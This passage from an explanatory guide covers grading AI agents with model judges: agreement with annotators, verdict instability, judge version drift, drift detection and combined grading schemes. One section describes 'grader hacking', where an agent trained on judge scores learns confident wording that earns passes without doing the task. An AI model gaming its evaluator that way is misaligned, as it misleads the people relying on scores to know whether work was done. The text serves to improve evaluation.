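The remedy is to check the claim against something the agent did not write, preferably with a database query. The prompt can also rule out some kinds of evidence. For example, the template in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) specifies that an agent's thought cannot replace a tool call.

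Judges also apply requirements that the rubric does not contain. A judge might fail the refund run because the agent did not apologise, although the shop's policy does not mention apologies. In Mohammadi's runs with a real agent, the step-checking judge failed four that each repeated a tool call but broke none of the checker's rules. If the shop doesn't mind a second lookup, it should state that in the rubric. Writing a pass condition for each criterion also helps, as does making the judge cite the criterion and the log line behind every fail.

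### When the graded system adapts to the judge

These errors become more damaging when developers train an agent on a judge's scores. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake. If confident messages score well, the agent can learn to write them without learning to issue refunds. OpenAI calls this "grader hacking" and suggests comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores. An agent that exploits the judge will get high scores from the judge and low scores from the experts.

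A small change in an agent's wording may be enough to change a model grader's verdict. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and the verdicts changed in roughly 20–25% of cases.

### How often the judge agreed with people: ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the more detailed recent checks of a judge. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks for AI assistants, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Code tests grade ten of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grades the other 90. The judge opens the files the agent created or changed and grades one criterion per turn, without seeing the reference answer. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

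Annotators graded a sample of 290 of these single-criterion decisions without knowing the judge's verdicts. For 278 of them there was a majority label, or a single label where only one person's was available:

| | Annotators pass | Annotators fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Judge fails | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 250 of the 278 decisions, or 89.9%, with a kappa of 0.75. Annotators confirmed 94% of the judge's passes but only 80% of its fails. On safety criteria, such as not revealing private information, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails.

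The judge's error rates on safety matter more because safety failures are uncommon. Across the whole benchmark, the judge found that runs met individual safety criteria 94% of the time. If the sample's error rates hold generally, about 7% of safety decisions should be fails. The judge's figure of 6% is close only because its false fails and false passes nearly cancel out, and it would have caught only about half of the real failures. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 17 fails, but it suggests that the judge's overall safety rate is more reliable than its verdict on a particular run.

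GPT-6.1 Sol also competed in the benchmark, so it graded its own work. It scored 61.4%, and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.5%. Narrow criteria probably limit a grader's bias towards its own answers, but a small bias could change the order at the top.

*PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning research, reported an F1 score of 0.83 for its best judge. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.

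F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + false positives + false negatives)

An F1 score depends on which verdict counts as positive. ShellBench's judge has an F1 of 0.93 if a pass counts as positive and 0.82 if a fail does. For this reason, and because the two tests used different tasks, the figures 0.83 and 89.9% alone don't show that judges improved between 2025 and 2026.

### Why agreement on criteria is not accuracy on tasks

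ShellBench's tasks have a median of 7.5 criteria, and one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run. In the sample, the judge passed 92% of the criteria that annotators passed. Suppose a run truly meets eight criteria and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that it passes the run is then

0.92^8 ≈ 0.51

so it would fail about half of all perfect runs. The real figure is probably better, because the sample contained an unusually large share of safety fails. If the judge wrongly failed only 3% of the criteria that a run met, it would pass 78% of perfect runs. Errors may also cluster in a few confusing runs, which would leave more of the others untouched. Agreement on single criteria does not reveal how the errors are distributed.

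A run that misses exactly one of eight criteria gets a false pass only if the judge wrongly passes that criterion and correctly passes the other seven. At the sample's error rates, this would happen about 9% of the time. Requiring every criterion therefore makes false passes rarer and false fails more common.

Some criteria also determine far more verdicts than others. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. The user had also asked for the files behind the decision, and 331 runs failed only because they did not name them all. If the judge were unreliable on that criterion, most of the task's grades could be wrong even though the judge's average agreement across all criteria was high.

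The criteria may also measure something other than what their labels suggest. One safety criterion requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of runs failed it. An answer also fails if it doesn't mention the pickup, so the criterion partly measures completeness. Even if a judge and an annotator agreed on every decision, their agreement would not show that the failed runs were unsafe.

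Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not establish the judge's accuracy on whole tasks. In a separate test, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Measuring whole-task accuracy would require people to grade complete runs, as experts have done for some web agents.

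## Why a model grader's verdict changes between runs and versions

Comparing a model judge with experts shows only how the judge performed that day. ShellBench's judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same submission, so a second comparison could have produced a different result. A judge can also change permanently when its developer releases a new version or a provider alters the system that runs it.

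The main evidence comes from five 2026 preprints, but newer models have already replaced most of the judges tested. The reported percentages are therefore a poor guide to current judges, though the same measurements will work on any judge.

### Sampling

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less probable words. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable word.

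Suppose a judge with a vague rubric would pass the refund run 60% of the time and fail it 40%. Two gradings then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, which is the judge's flip rate on that run. At temperature zero the flip rate might well fall to zero, and the consistent verdicts would hide the nearly even split.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much of the variance between repeated gradings comes from sampling. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Eleven of them then graded a subset at temperature zero. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the judge. Each judge's average score moved by no more than nine points, so sampling scattered the scores without making the judges noticeably stricter or more lenient.

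### What can still vary at temperature zero

Only one of Sunkavalli's judges became fully repeatable at temperature zero. Earlier research on language models offers three explanations for the variation that remains.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change the grader's next word if two words are almost equally probable, and one different word early in the grader's reasoning can lead to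 a different verdict.

Routing inside the model may also change the verdict. Many large models contain smaller networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Other customers' requests in the same batch may affect which experts process the judge's prompt. The provider may also run requests on different generations of hardware, which can produce slightly different calculations.

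All three explanations remain hypotheses for model judges, because a customer of a cloud service cannot see the batches, the routing or the hardware. Researchers have, however, measured how often the verdict changes.

### How often verdicts flipped

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026), who works at Google, tested four judges at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, on prompts from two benchmarks, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Every judge graded every comparison ten times. The answers never changed, so any difference in the verdicts came from the judge or the system running it.

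Ten gradings make 45 pairs, and the flip rate of a comparison is the share of those pairs that disagree. If one answer wins a of the ten gradings and the other wins the rest,

flip rate = a × (10 − a) / 45

One dissenting verdict gives a flip rate of 20%, and a five-five split gives 56%. The table shows each judge's average flip rate and how often the set of models in its top three or top five on Arena-Hard differed between two of its own runs.

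| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | never | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | never | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | never | never |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |

(The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, had an overall flip rate of 4.94% on the Arena-Hard comparisons, but all the flips came from 12.5% of them. On those comparisons its flip rate averaged about 40%, while on the other 87.5% it gave the same verdict all ten times. Only about a quarter of the unstable comparisons had a single verdict that differed from the rest, and half had a split of seven to three or closer. The average flip rate on unstable comparisons was similar for all four judges, so the judges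 differed mainly in how many of their comparisons were unstable.

These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply to a repeated request. Caching could partly explain Haiku's near-perfect stability. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one might make it more or less stable.

### Why some rankings held and others did not

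Gemini changed its mind on one comparison in eight, yet its top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. Averaging explains most of this. If a judge prefers an answer with probability p, two gradings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), exactly half as much. Leaving ties aside, the judge's inconsistency therefore gives a model's win rate a standard error of

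√(flip rate / (2 × number of prompts)) = √(0.0494 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

This comes to about one point in the gap between two models. That is often enough to reverse the order of models that are nearly tied, but hardly ever enough for models several points apart. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.6% and 39.3% of their comparisons, and Gemini ranked them in the opposite order in four of ten runs.

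Ayyagari attributes the changes in the top places to noisier judges. That explanation fits Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard its flip rate was barely higher than Gemini's, and Sonnet 4.6's was lower. Near-ties at the cut-off probably matter more. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but two models were nearly tied for fifth place in its ranking, so a few flips were enough to swap them. A low flip rate therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking, and Gemini's ranking may have been stable partly because it had no close rivals around third and fifth place.

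The choice of prompts caused more uncertainty than the judge's inconsistency. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the total standard error on 500 prompts is about 2.2 points, and the judge's inconsistency accounts for little of it. Ayyagari tested this by repeatedly resampling the prompts, the judge runs, or both, and checking whether the higher-ranked model in each pair of models adjacent in the ranking stayed ahead at least 95% of the time. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, three of the nine pairs failed this test when only the judge run varied. Six failed when only the prompts varied, and six failed when both did, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number of pairs unsettled. As with repeated runs of an agent, re-running the judge does not remove the need for more prompts.

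Verdict flips will mostly cancel out in the agent's average score over 500 cases, but they matter if the shop wants to know how the agent handled one customer's refund, because that run may be among the 12.5% with unstable verdicts.

### How much freedom the judge has

Flip rates also depend on what the evaluator asks the judge to decide. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this with a wargame, an exercise in which players take the roles of opposing organisations and a referee rules on each move. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The rulebook converts this chance into a target number:

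target = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5 + 1

An action succeeds if a 20-sided die plus a bonus reaches a target. The rulebook sets the target at 9 for a stated chance of 60%, and gives the bonus mainly for having more arguments for the action than against it. In one example, the die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own numbers, it chose a target of 12 and no bonus, and the same action failed.

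Epstein had two judges rule on 378 scripted actions and kept every die roll fixed. Under one method the judge started from the rulebook's figure and could adjust it, with a reason. Under the other it set the target from its own view. Both methods gave it the same information. When the judges ruled on the actions again, the following shares of outcomes changed:

| Judge | Starting from the rulebook's figure | Free |
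|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein expected some difference, since a judge with a fixed starting point has less room to vary. But the judges did more than copy the rulebook's target. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though Opus kept the target in only 16% of rulings and Gemini kept it in 93%.

It is also easy to mistake a judge's inconsistency for a disagreement between judges. Replacing Opus with Gemini under the free method changed 17.5% of outcomes, but two equivalent judges with this much inconsistency would disagree on 14.7% anyway. The remaining gap of about three points is too small to confirm with nine games.

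A pass rate can hide most of these changes. Epstein also took the median ruling of a panel of four judges from different developers. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of passes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became passes and 16 passes became failures. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and that finding changed in at least one game on every re-run.

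For the refund run, a free judge might answer the question "How well did the agent handle this, from 0 to 10?" A more constrained judge might start at 10, subtract five points if the refund came before the identity check, and then adjust the score by at most two points, giving a reason. The wargame suggests that the constrained judge would be more consistent, but Epstein stresses that nobody has tested whether the result carries over to grading AI work with a rubric. Epstein runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could profit from wider use of these methods.

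The experiment measured only stability, since the game has no correct rulings to compare with. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far stability and correctness can differ. The judges it tested assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. They kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

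### What a model name refers to

The model name in a grading script, such as "gemini-2.5-pro", is often an alias that the provider can point at a newer version. A dated name is safer, but the evaluator still can't tell from it which hardware, software or settings the provider uses to run the model. Several companies may also offer the same model.

Little is known about how much this provider routing affects verdicts. Ayyagari deliberately used one platform and so did not compare providers. Sunkavalli also used a single platform, Amazon Bedrock, and notes that a version change there may alter the serving system as well as the model.

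Epstein also compared two ways of calling Opus 5, a plain request and a request sent through an agent program with its own instructions and tools. Switching between them changed 5.0% of outcomes under the rulebook method and 14.6% under the free one. Neither figure was clearly larger than the share that changed when the same request was repeated.

A silent update, in which the provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, would be harder to notice. None of the five studies detected one, so its effect on judges remains an unmeasured risk. Ayyagari's platform reported the same version throughout, but a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the reported version. Epstein's repeats came about six weeks after the first rulings and used model names without fixed versions, so a silent update could explain some of the flips.

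Retirement is easier to detect, and it happened twice. It also prevents anyone from using the same judge to regrade an old run. Sunkavalli had each judge grade 12 fixed essays at intervals to check that it hadn't changed. Partway through the study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, which then failed all 12 checks. It had graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. Ayyagari lost access to an older version of Gemini Pro in the same way and had to drop a planned comparison.

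### Three ways a new version can differ

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as evaluators often expect. It compared three pairs of successive models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these models and keep the exact files, which rules out silent updates. The judges scored research proposals based on conference submissions, some with flaws that human reviewers had identified.

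Zhang and Yang describe version v of a judge with the formula

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here x is the item and z(x) lists the judge's assessments of it on separate criteria. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is a constant that makes the judge more lenient or more severe, and g_v converts the total into the final score. A new version of the judge can change any of these. A different b_v shifts every total by the same amount, different weights can change the order of the items, and a flatter g_v separates items less, so that different items receive the same score.

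Suppose the shop's judge rates policy compliance and courtesy, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The refund run gets 2 for policy and 9 for courtesy. Another run, in which the agent checked identity first but was curt, gets 7 and 5.

| Change in the judge | Refund run | Curt run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Origin: one point more lenient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Order: the two weights change places | 6.9 | 5.6 |
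| Resolution: nearly everything scores 6 | 6 | 6 |

Subtracting a point corrects the change of origin, but no similar adjustment works for the other two changes, because the new scores put the runs in the wrong order or no longer distinguish them. The shop can't see a real judge's weights, so it has to infer the kind of change from the scores.

The three pairs of models changed in different ways. Qwen's new version was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma's average barely moved on the main set of proposals, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal did not close the gaps, which suggests that the versions differ in judgement rather than knowledge.

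Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, which made the scores uninformative. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model graded code reviews without this problem, so the failure was specific to this combination of model, prompt and task.

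After the Mistral update, 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed, but grading again with an unchanged version already replaced about 45% on average, so the update added only about 14 points. The choice was mostly arbitrary because 93% of scores were tied, which means at least 69 of the 90 selected proposals must have come from the tied group. Gemma's selection changed by less, 39%, but 35 points of that went beyond ordinary re-run noise, making it much stronger evidence that a new version can reorder items.

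Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls before a new judge goes into use. Both versions grade a small set of items from the same field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The evaluator then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new judge |
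| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's ranking agrees with its own repeat | Re-grade the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree about the pass mark on more than 10% of items | Calibrate the new scores against the old |

The order matters because calibrating a judge that gives everything a 6 achieves nothing. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then fixed them and tried the audit on two further pairs. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the recommended action was calibration. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions' pass-or-fail verdicts differed on 33% of items before calibration and 19% after. Many individual verdicts can still change even when the audit picks the right action.

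### Re-grading fixed items over time

Without such a check, a school tracking scores over time could mistake a change of model for a change in its students' writing. The average score for the same set of Sunkavalli's essays rose by 45 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by 133 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Three other model changes moved the average by −19, +125 and −71 points.

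A small set of fixed essays is enough to catch the larger shifts. The evaluator grades them with both versions and compares the scores essay by essay. The standard error of the average difference is

standard deviation of the differences / √(number of essays)

In Sunkavalli's data, the standard deviation ranged from 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions, so 20 essays give a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. A 19-point shift is easy to miss with so few essays, though a 133-point shift is obvious. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

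If people have also scored the fixed essays, the evaluator can correct each version's scores for its average error. With 100 such essays, this correction reduced the false drop of 133 points to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. It corrects only averages, so the versions still disagree about individual essays. The evaluator needs to collect the old version's scores before its provider retires it, because the comparison is impossible without them.

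### Has the judge changed, or the agent?

Suppose a judge grades the shop's live conversations every day and the average score begins to fall. The agent may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. A wrong diagnosis could mean needlessly rolling back a working agent or leaving a faulty one in service.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the agent by using anchors, a fixed set of old conversations that people have already scored. The current judge re-grades one anchor at regular intervals, between the live items. A change in the agent can't affect these old conversations, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

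It is hard to tell when a change in the gap is more than chance. People often run a standard significance test after every new score, but this has the same flaw as stopping a test when the score looks good. In Li's experiments, this method raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

Li uses a running bet instead. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each time an anchor is re-graded, the method bets part of the stake on the judge's grading having shifted in a particular direction. If the judge has not changed, the bet is fair and the stake does not grow on average. The probability that the stake ever reaches 40, the alarm threshold, is then at most 1 in 40, however long the monitoring continues. With one score per item and two bets, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

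A separate alarm watches the live scores, and a rule combines the two:

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, alone, or within a set number of items after the live one, the judge has changed.
- If the live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm stays silent or comes later than that, the agent has changed.

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and the live alarm may go off first. If each re-graded anchor increases the stake by 10%, the stake needs 39 anchors to reach 40. With one anchor for every ten live items, that takes about 390 live items. If the shop waited for only 300 items after a quick live alarm, it could blame the agent for a change in the judge. Re-grading anchors more often reduces this risk but costs more.

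Li tested the method on two deliberate changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method gave the right verdict in all 60 trials. For a stricter grading prompt, which also lowered the live scores, it was right in 110 of 120 trials with a waiting period of 300 items. On a second dataset, of summaries, it correctly identified the stricter prompt in all 240 trials, because the prompt moved those scores further and the anchor alarm went off sooner.

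If the agent and the judge change at about the same time, the rule identifies the judge as the cause. Li chose this deliberately, since a changed judge makes the live scores untrustworthy. The shop therefore still has to re-grade its recent conversations with a corrected judge before concluding that the agent is fine. The anchors can also miss a change that affects only cases unlike them. If they contain no refunds, a new version of the judge could stop detecting late identity checks without setting off the alarm.

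## Mixed schemes: combining checks, models and people

Re-grading old conversations can reveal that a judge has changed, but it doesn't correct any verdicts. Mixed schemes use more graders to change the result. Some combine several graders on one run and return a single verdict, which the shop needs if it wants to know how the agent treated a particular customer. In others, a judge grades many runs, people label a sample of them, and the labels correct the overall pass rate without changing any individual verdict.

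### Combining graders on one run

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: require every grader to pass the run, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or use a hybrid of the two. Schemes also differ in which runs each grader checks. A program can grade first and send only the runs it passes to a judge, or two graders can grade every run and a person can decide the ones they disagree on.

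| Scheme | The shop's rule | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | The refund exists, the identity check came first and the message gives the right date | Fails two of the three criteria, so fails |
| Weighted sum | 50 points for the refund, 30 for the order of steps, 20 for the message; 70 to pass | Scores 50, so fails |
| Check before judge | Code checks the refund and the order of steps; a judge reads the message only if both are right | Fails at the code check |
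| Escalation | A database query and a judge with the tool log both grade; a manager settles disagreements | Query passes, judge fails, manager fails it under the written policy |

The weighted verdict depends heavily on the weights. If the refund were worth 70 points, the same run would pass despite the late identity check and the wrong date. A weighted sum lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. That is reasonable for courtesy and clarity, but not for identity checks. In a hybrid scheme, the shop could make the identity check and the refund limit compulsory and add up points for the rest.

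Running the code checks before the judge saves money. If code fails 400 of 1,000 runs, the judge reads only the other 600. But the shop also learns less. The refund run fails the code check, so nobody reads its closing message. A developer could fix the order of the steps and discover the false promise in that message only in the next round of testing.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a code check passes 95% of true successes and a judge passes 90%. If their errors are independent and both must pass a run, then

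sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

Suppose also that the check wrongly passes 10% of true failures and the judge 20%:

false-pass rate = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Together they pass far fewer bad runs than either would alone, but they fail about one good run in seven.

However, the graders' errors are often correlated, especially if both see only the database. If the judge passes every bad run that the check passes, the combined false-pass rate is 0.10, five times the calculated figure. Sensitivity changes much less, from 0.85 if the graders wrongly fail different runs to 0.90 if these errors overlap as much as possible. Correlation therefore mainly weakens protection against false passes, which is the usual reason for adding a second grader.

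Rewording the rubric may not remove the errors that judges share. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric that a panel of judges had disagreed on. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Giving graders different evidence is probably a better way to make their errors independent, for example by showing one the closing message and the other the refunds table.

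### Why failures need review too

If the judge reviews only the runs that the check passed, it can catch false passes but cannot correct the result for a good run that the check wrongly failed. Even with a perfect judge, sensitivity could not exceed the check's 0.95.

The shop could let the judge overturn the check's failures, so that a pass from either grader is enough. This accepts nearly all the good runs but also many bad ones. Sending disagreements to a person avoids that. The table assumes independent errors, equal numbers of true successes and failures, and a person who is always right.

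| Rule | Sensitivity | False-pass rate | Runs a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 0.86 | 0.02 | None |
| Either may pass | 0.995 | 0.28 | None |
| A person settles disagreements | 0.995 | 0.02 | 20% |

Under escalation, the remaining errors are runs that both graders get wrong in the same way. Nobody reads those runs, so the shop should also give the person a random sample of runs on which the graders agree.

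Human graders' decisions may depend on what they are shown. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined tests that ask models to detect unsupported statements. Two people separately graded up to 100 items on which the original label and two models did not all agree. They could see the original label and both models' reasons. This helps people find the relevant passage, but a persuasive explanation may also influence them.

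*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a stricter procedure. After ruling on disagreements between two judges, the author asked two people who had no role in building the benchmark to rule on 62 of 174 disagreements, without seeing either judge's verdict or each other's answers. Their rulings reproduced the pattern the author had found. The author rightly claims no more than that, because a sample of disagreements provides no evidence about cases in which both judges make the same mistake.

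### DISCERN: a program, a model and a human ruling

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, used escalation to grade agents on life-science research. Their benchmark has 203 tasks at three levels: checking data, analysing it and proposing hypotheses. Some tasks contain a planted problem, while others have sound data and test whether the agent raises false alarms. Grading at the first two levels, which have 181 tasks, follows four steps:

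1. A program compares the agent's output with a reference solution, using a rubric stored with the task.
2. A language model independently works out the grade from the same files.
3. A person rules on every disagreement, using the recorded evidence.
4. The researchers store the ruling in a ledger.

The person checks the model's stated reason against the rubric to catch any requirement the model has added. For GPT-6 Astra, the ledger has 28 rulings on grades at these two levels.

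In one task, the agent measures how much DNA carries a chemical mark associated with silent genes. The mark covers broad regions, but the standard software looks for narrow ones by default, so it runs without an error and reports 3.4 million DNA letters instead of the reference answer of 6.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the setting, reported 6.43 million and identified the problem in its answer. The grading program put it in the top band, but a person then lowered its score for how well its conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis, leaving it with 87.1 out of 100.

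Claude Opus 5 also changed the setting and named the problem, but it reported 28.21 million, more than four times the reference. The score is the average of four equally weighted parts: the accuracy of the result, recognition of the problem, the method, and the calibration of the conclusions. Claude Opus 5 received no marks for accuracy, so it would have failed under a scheme that required all four, but with averaging it scored 50.

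The four parts also overlap. The scores for accuracy and method were identical in 77.7% of 816 evaluations, partly because they drew on the same evidence. Averaging the parts as if they were separate gives extra weight to whatever accuracy and method share.

Huang and colleagues later found that a missing flag had made their scoring code treat 34 analysis tasks with planted problems as if they had none. Correcting this changed 70 of 612 task scores and 23 of the 48 averages (one for each model in each research area). The researchers had kept the findings of the program and the verifying model, so they could correct the scores without repeating any tasks or rereading any transcripts. The error was only in the later step that converted those findings into scores, so comparing the two graders could not have exposed it.

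The researchers kept the old totals and a dated list of the changes, but their records have gaps. Ten of the 72 results in one group of tasks have no grade from the verifying model. For two research areas, they reconstructed some early rulings from final totals and keep these in a separate ledger so that nobody mistakes them for original notes.

### RECLAIM: a model investigates and code decides

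*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reversed these roles. Agents in the benchmark try to reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers, and a model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits each attempt. It treats the agent's report as unverified and traces every number to the computation that produced it. If the logs aren't enough to check a claim, the auditor writes and runs its own scripts to recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

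The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10 and records each violation as a flag with a severity. Fixed code then applies the penalties. A serious flag, such as one for copying a number from the paper, reduces the score to zero. A final score of 8 or more counts as a successful reproduction.

The code ensures that the same flag always has the same consequence, but it doesn't check whether the flag is correct. If the shop used this design and the auditor flagged "refund before identity check", the code would fail the run however polite the closing message was. It would also fail a good run if the auditor had misread the log.

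Three people split the 396 runs that started and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor counted 73 successful reproductions, and its F1 against the human grades was 0.82. If the people also counted about 73, they and the auditor agreed on about 60, and each side counted about 13 that the other rejected. Because only one person graded each run, it is hard to know how many of these differences were the auditor's mistakes.

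### CLASHarness: code and judgment in one test

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines code checks and a judge within the same test. Its 600 tasks give an agent contradictory information, such as another agent's claim that a software release is working and a dashboard that shows it failing. A run passes only if it meets every required check. Of the 3,284 required checks, 34.9% are code and 65.1% are criteria for the judge, which grades each one three times and takes the majority verdict.

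GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks but only 28.7% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed 13.8% of the tasks. It passed more because its failures were concentrated in some tasks, which left more of the others with no failures. These are the agent's failures, not grading errors, but they show how misleading it can be to multiply pass rates as if they were independent.

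Lai and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the code checks and the judged criteria. A value of 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. This compares rankings of models, and two graders can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about individual runs. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Runs passed by agent A | Runs passed by agent B |
|---|---|---|
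| Code checks | 1–50 | 1–40 |
| Judge | 51–100 | 61–100 |

Both graders rank A first, but they never pass the same run.

Code checks and judged criteria also measure partly different abilities. At the level of individual checks, the correlation between finding the visual evidence and resolving the conflict was only 0.02. The 0.90 figure therefore doesn't validate the judge. Other judges produced nearly the same rankings, but no human study has tested the judged criteria. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they rely on code checks alone for several of their main findings about why agents fail.

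### Correcting a pass rate with a random sample

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 refund runs. The shop picks 100 at random and asks its managers to grade them. On these 100, the judge passes 62 and the managers pass 56. The judge is therefore six points too generous on the sample, and the shop applies the same correction to its overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample)

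= 60% + (56% − 62%) = 54%

This works because, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the human verdict on a run equals the judge's verdict plus the difference between the two. The human average over all 1,000 runs therefore equals the judge's average plus the average difference. The shop knows the judge's average exactly, so people only need to grade a random sample of runs, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference.

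The managers' own 56% is also an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't use the judge's verdicts on the other 900 runs. The judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many good runs, and the corrected rate adjusts for this. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

Its precision depends on how often the judge and the managers disagree, not just on the overall gap. Both judges below are six points too generous on the 100 labelled runs:

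| | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | ρ² with people | Standard error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good judge | 10 | 4 | 0.51 | 3.8 points |
| Poor judge | 22 | 16 | 0.05 | 6.0 points |

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the managers'. The managers' labels alone have a standard error of 5.0 points, so the shop would do better to ignore the poor judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping any judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

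The correction also requires the same judge, with the same prompt and version, to grade both the labelled and unlabelled runs. The shop must not tune the judge on the labelled runs, because the judge would then probably do better on those runs than on the others, and the correction would be too small.

Finally, the managers' verdicts have to be right. If the managers overlook late identity checks, the corrected rate will be wrong in the same way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore advises combining human verdicts with an LLM judge's only where people would agree substantially with each other. Even if the 54% is accurate, the shop can't tell from it which of the judge's 600 passes were wrong.

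### Correcting with known error rates

The shop may already have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on other labelled runs. The judge's passes consist of the true successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly passes:

judge's pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

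If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80, a judge's pass rate of 60% becomes

(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%

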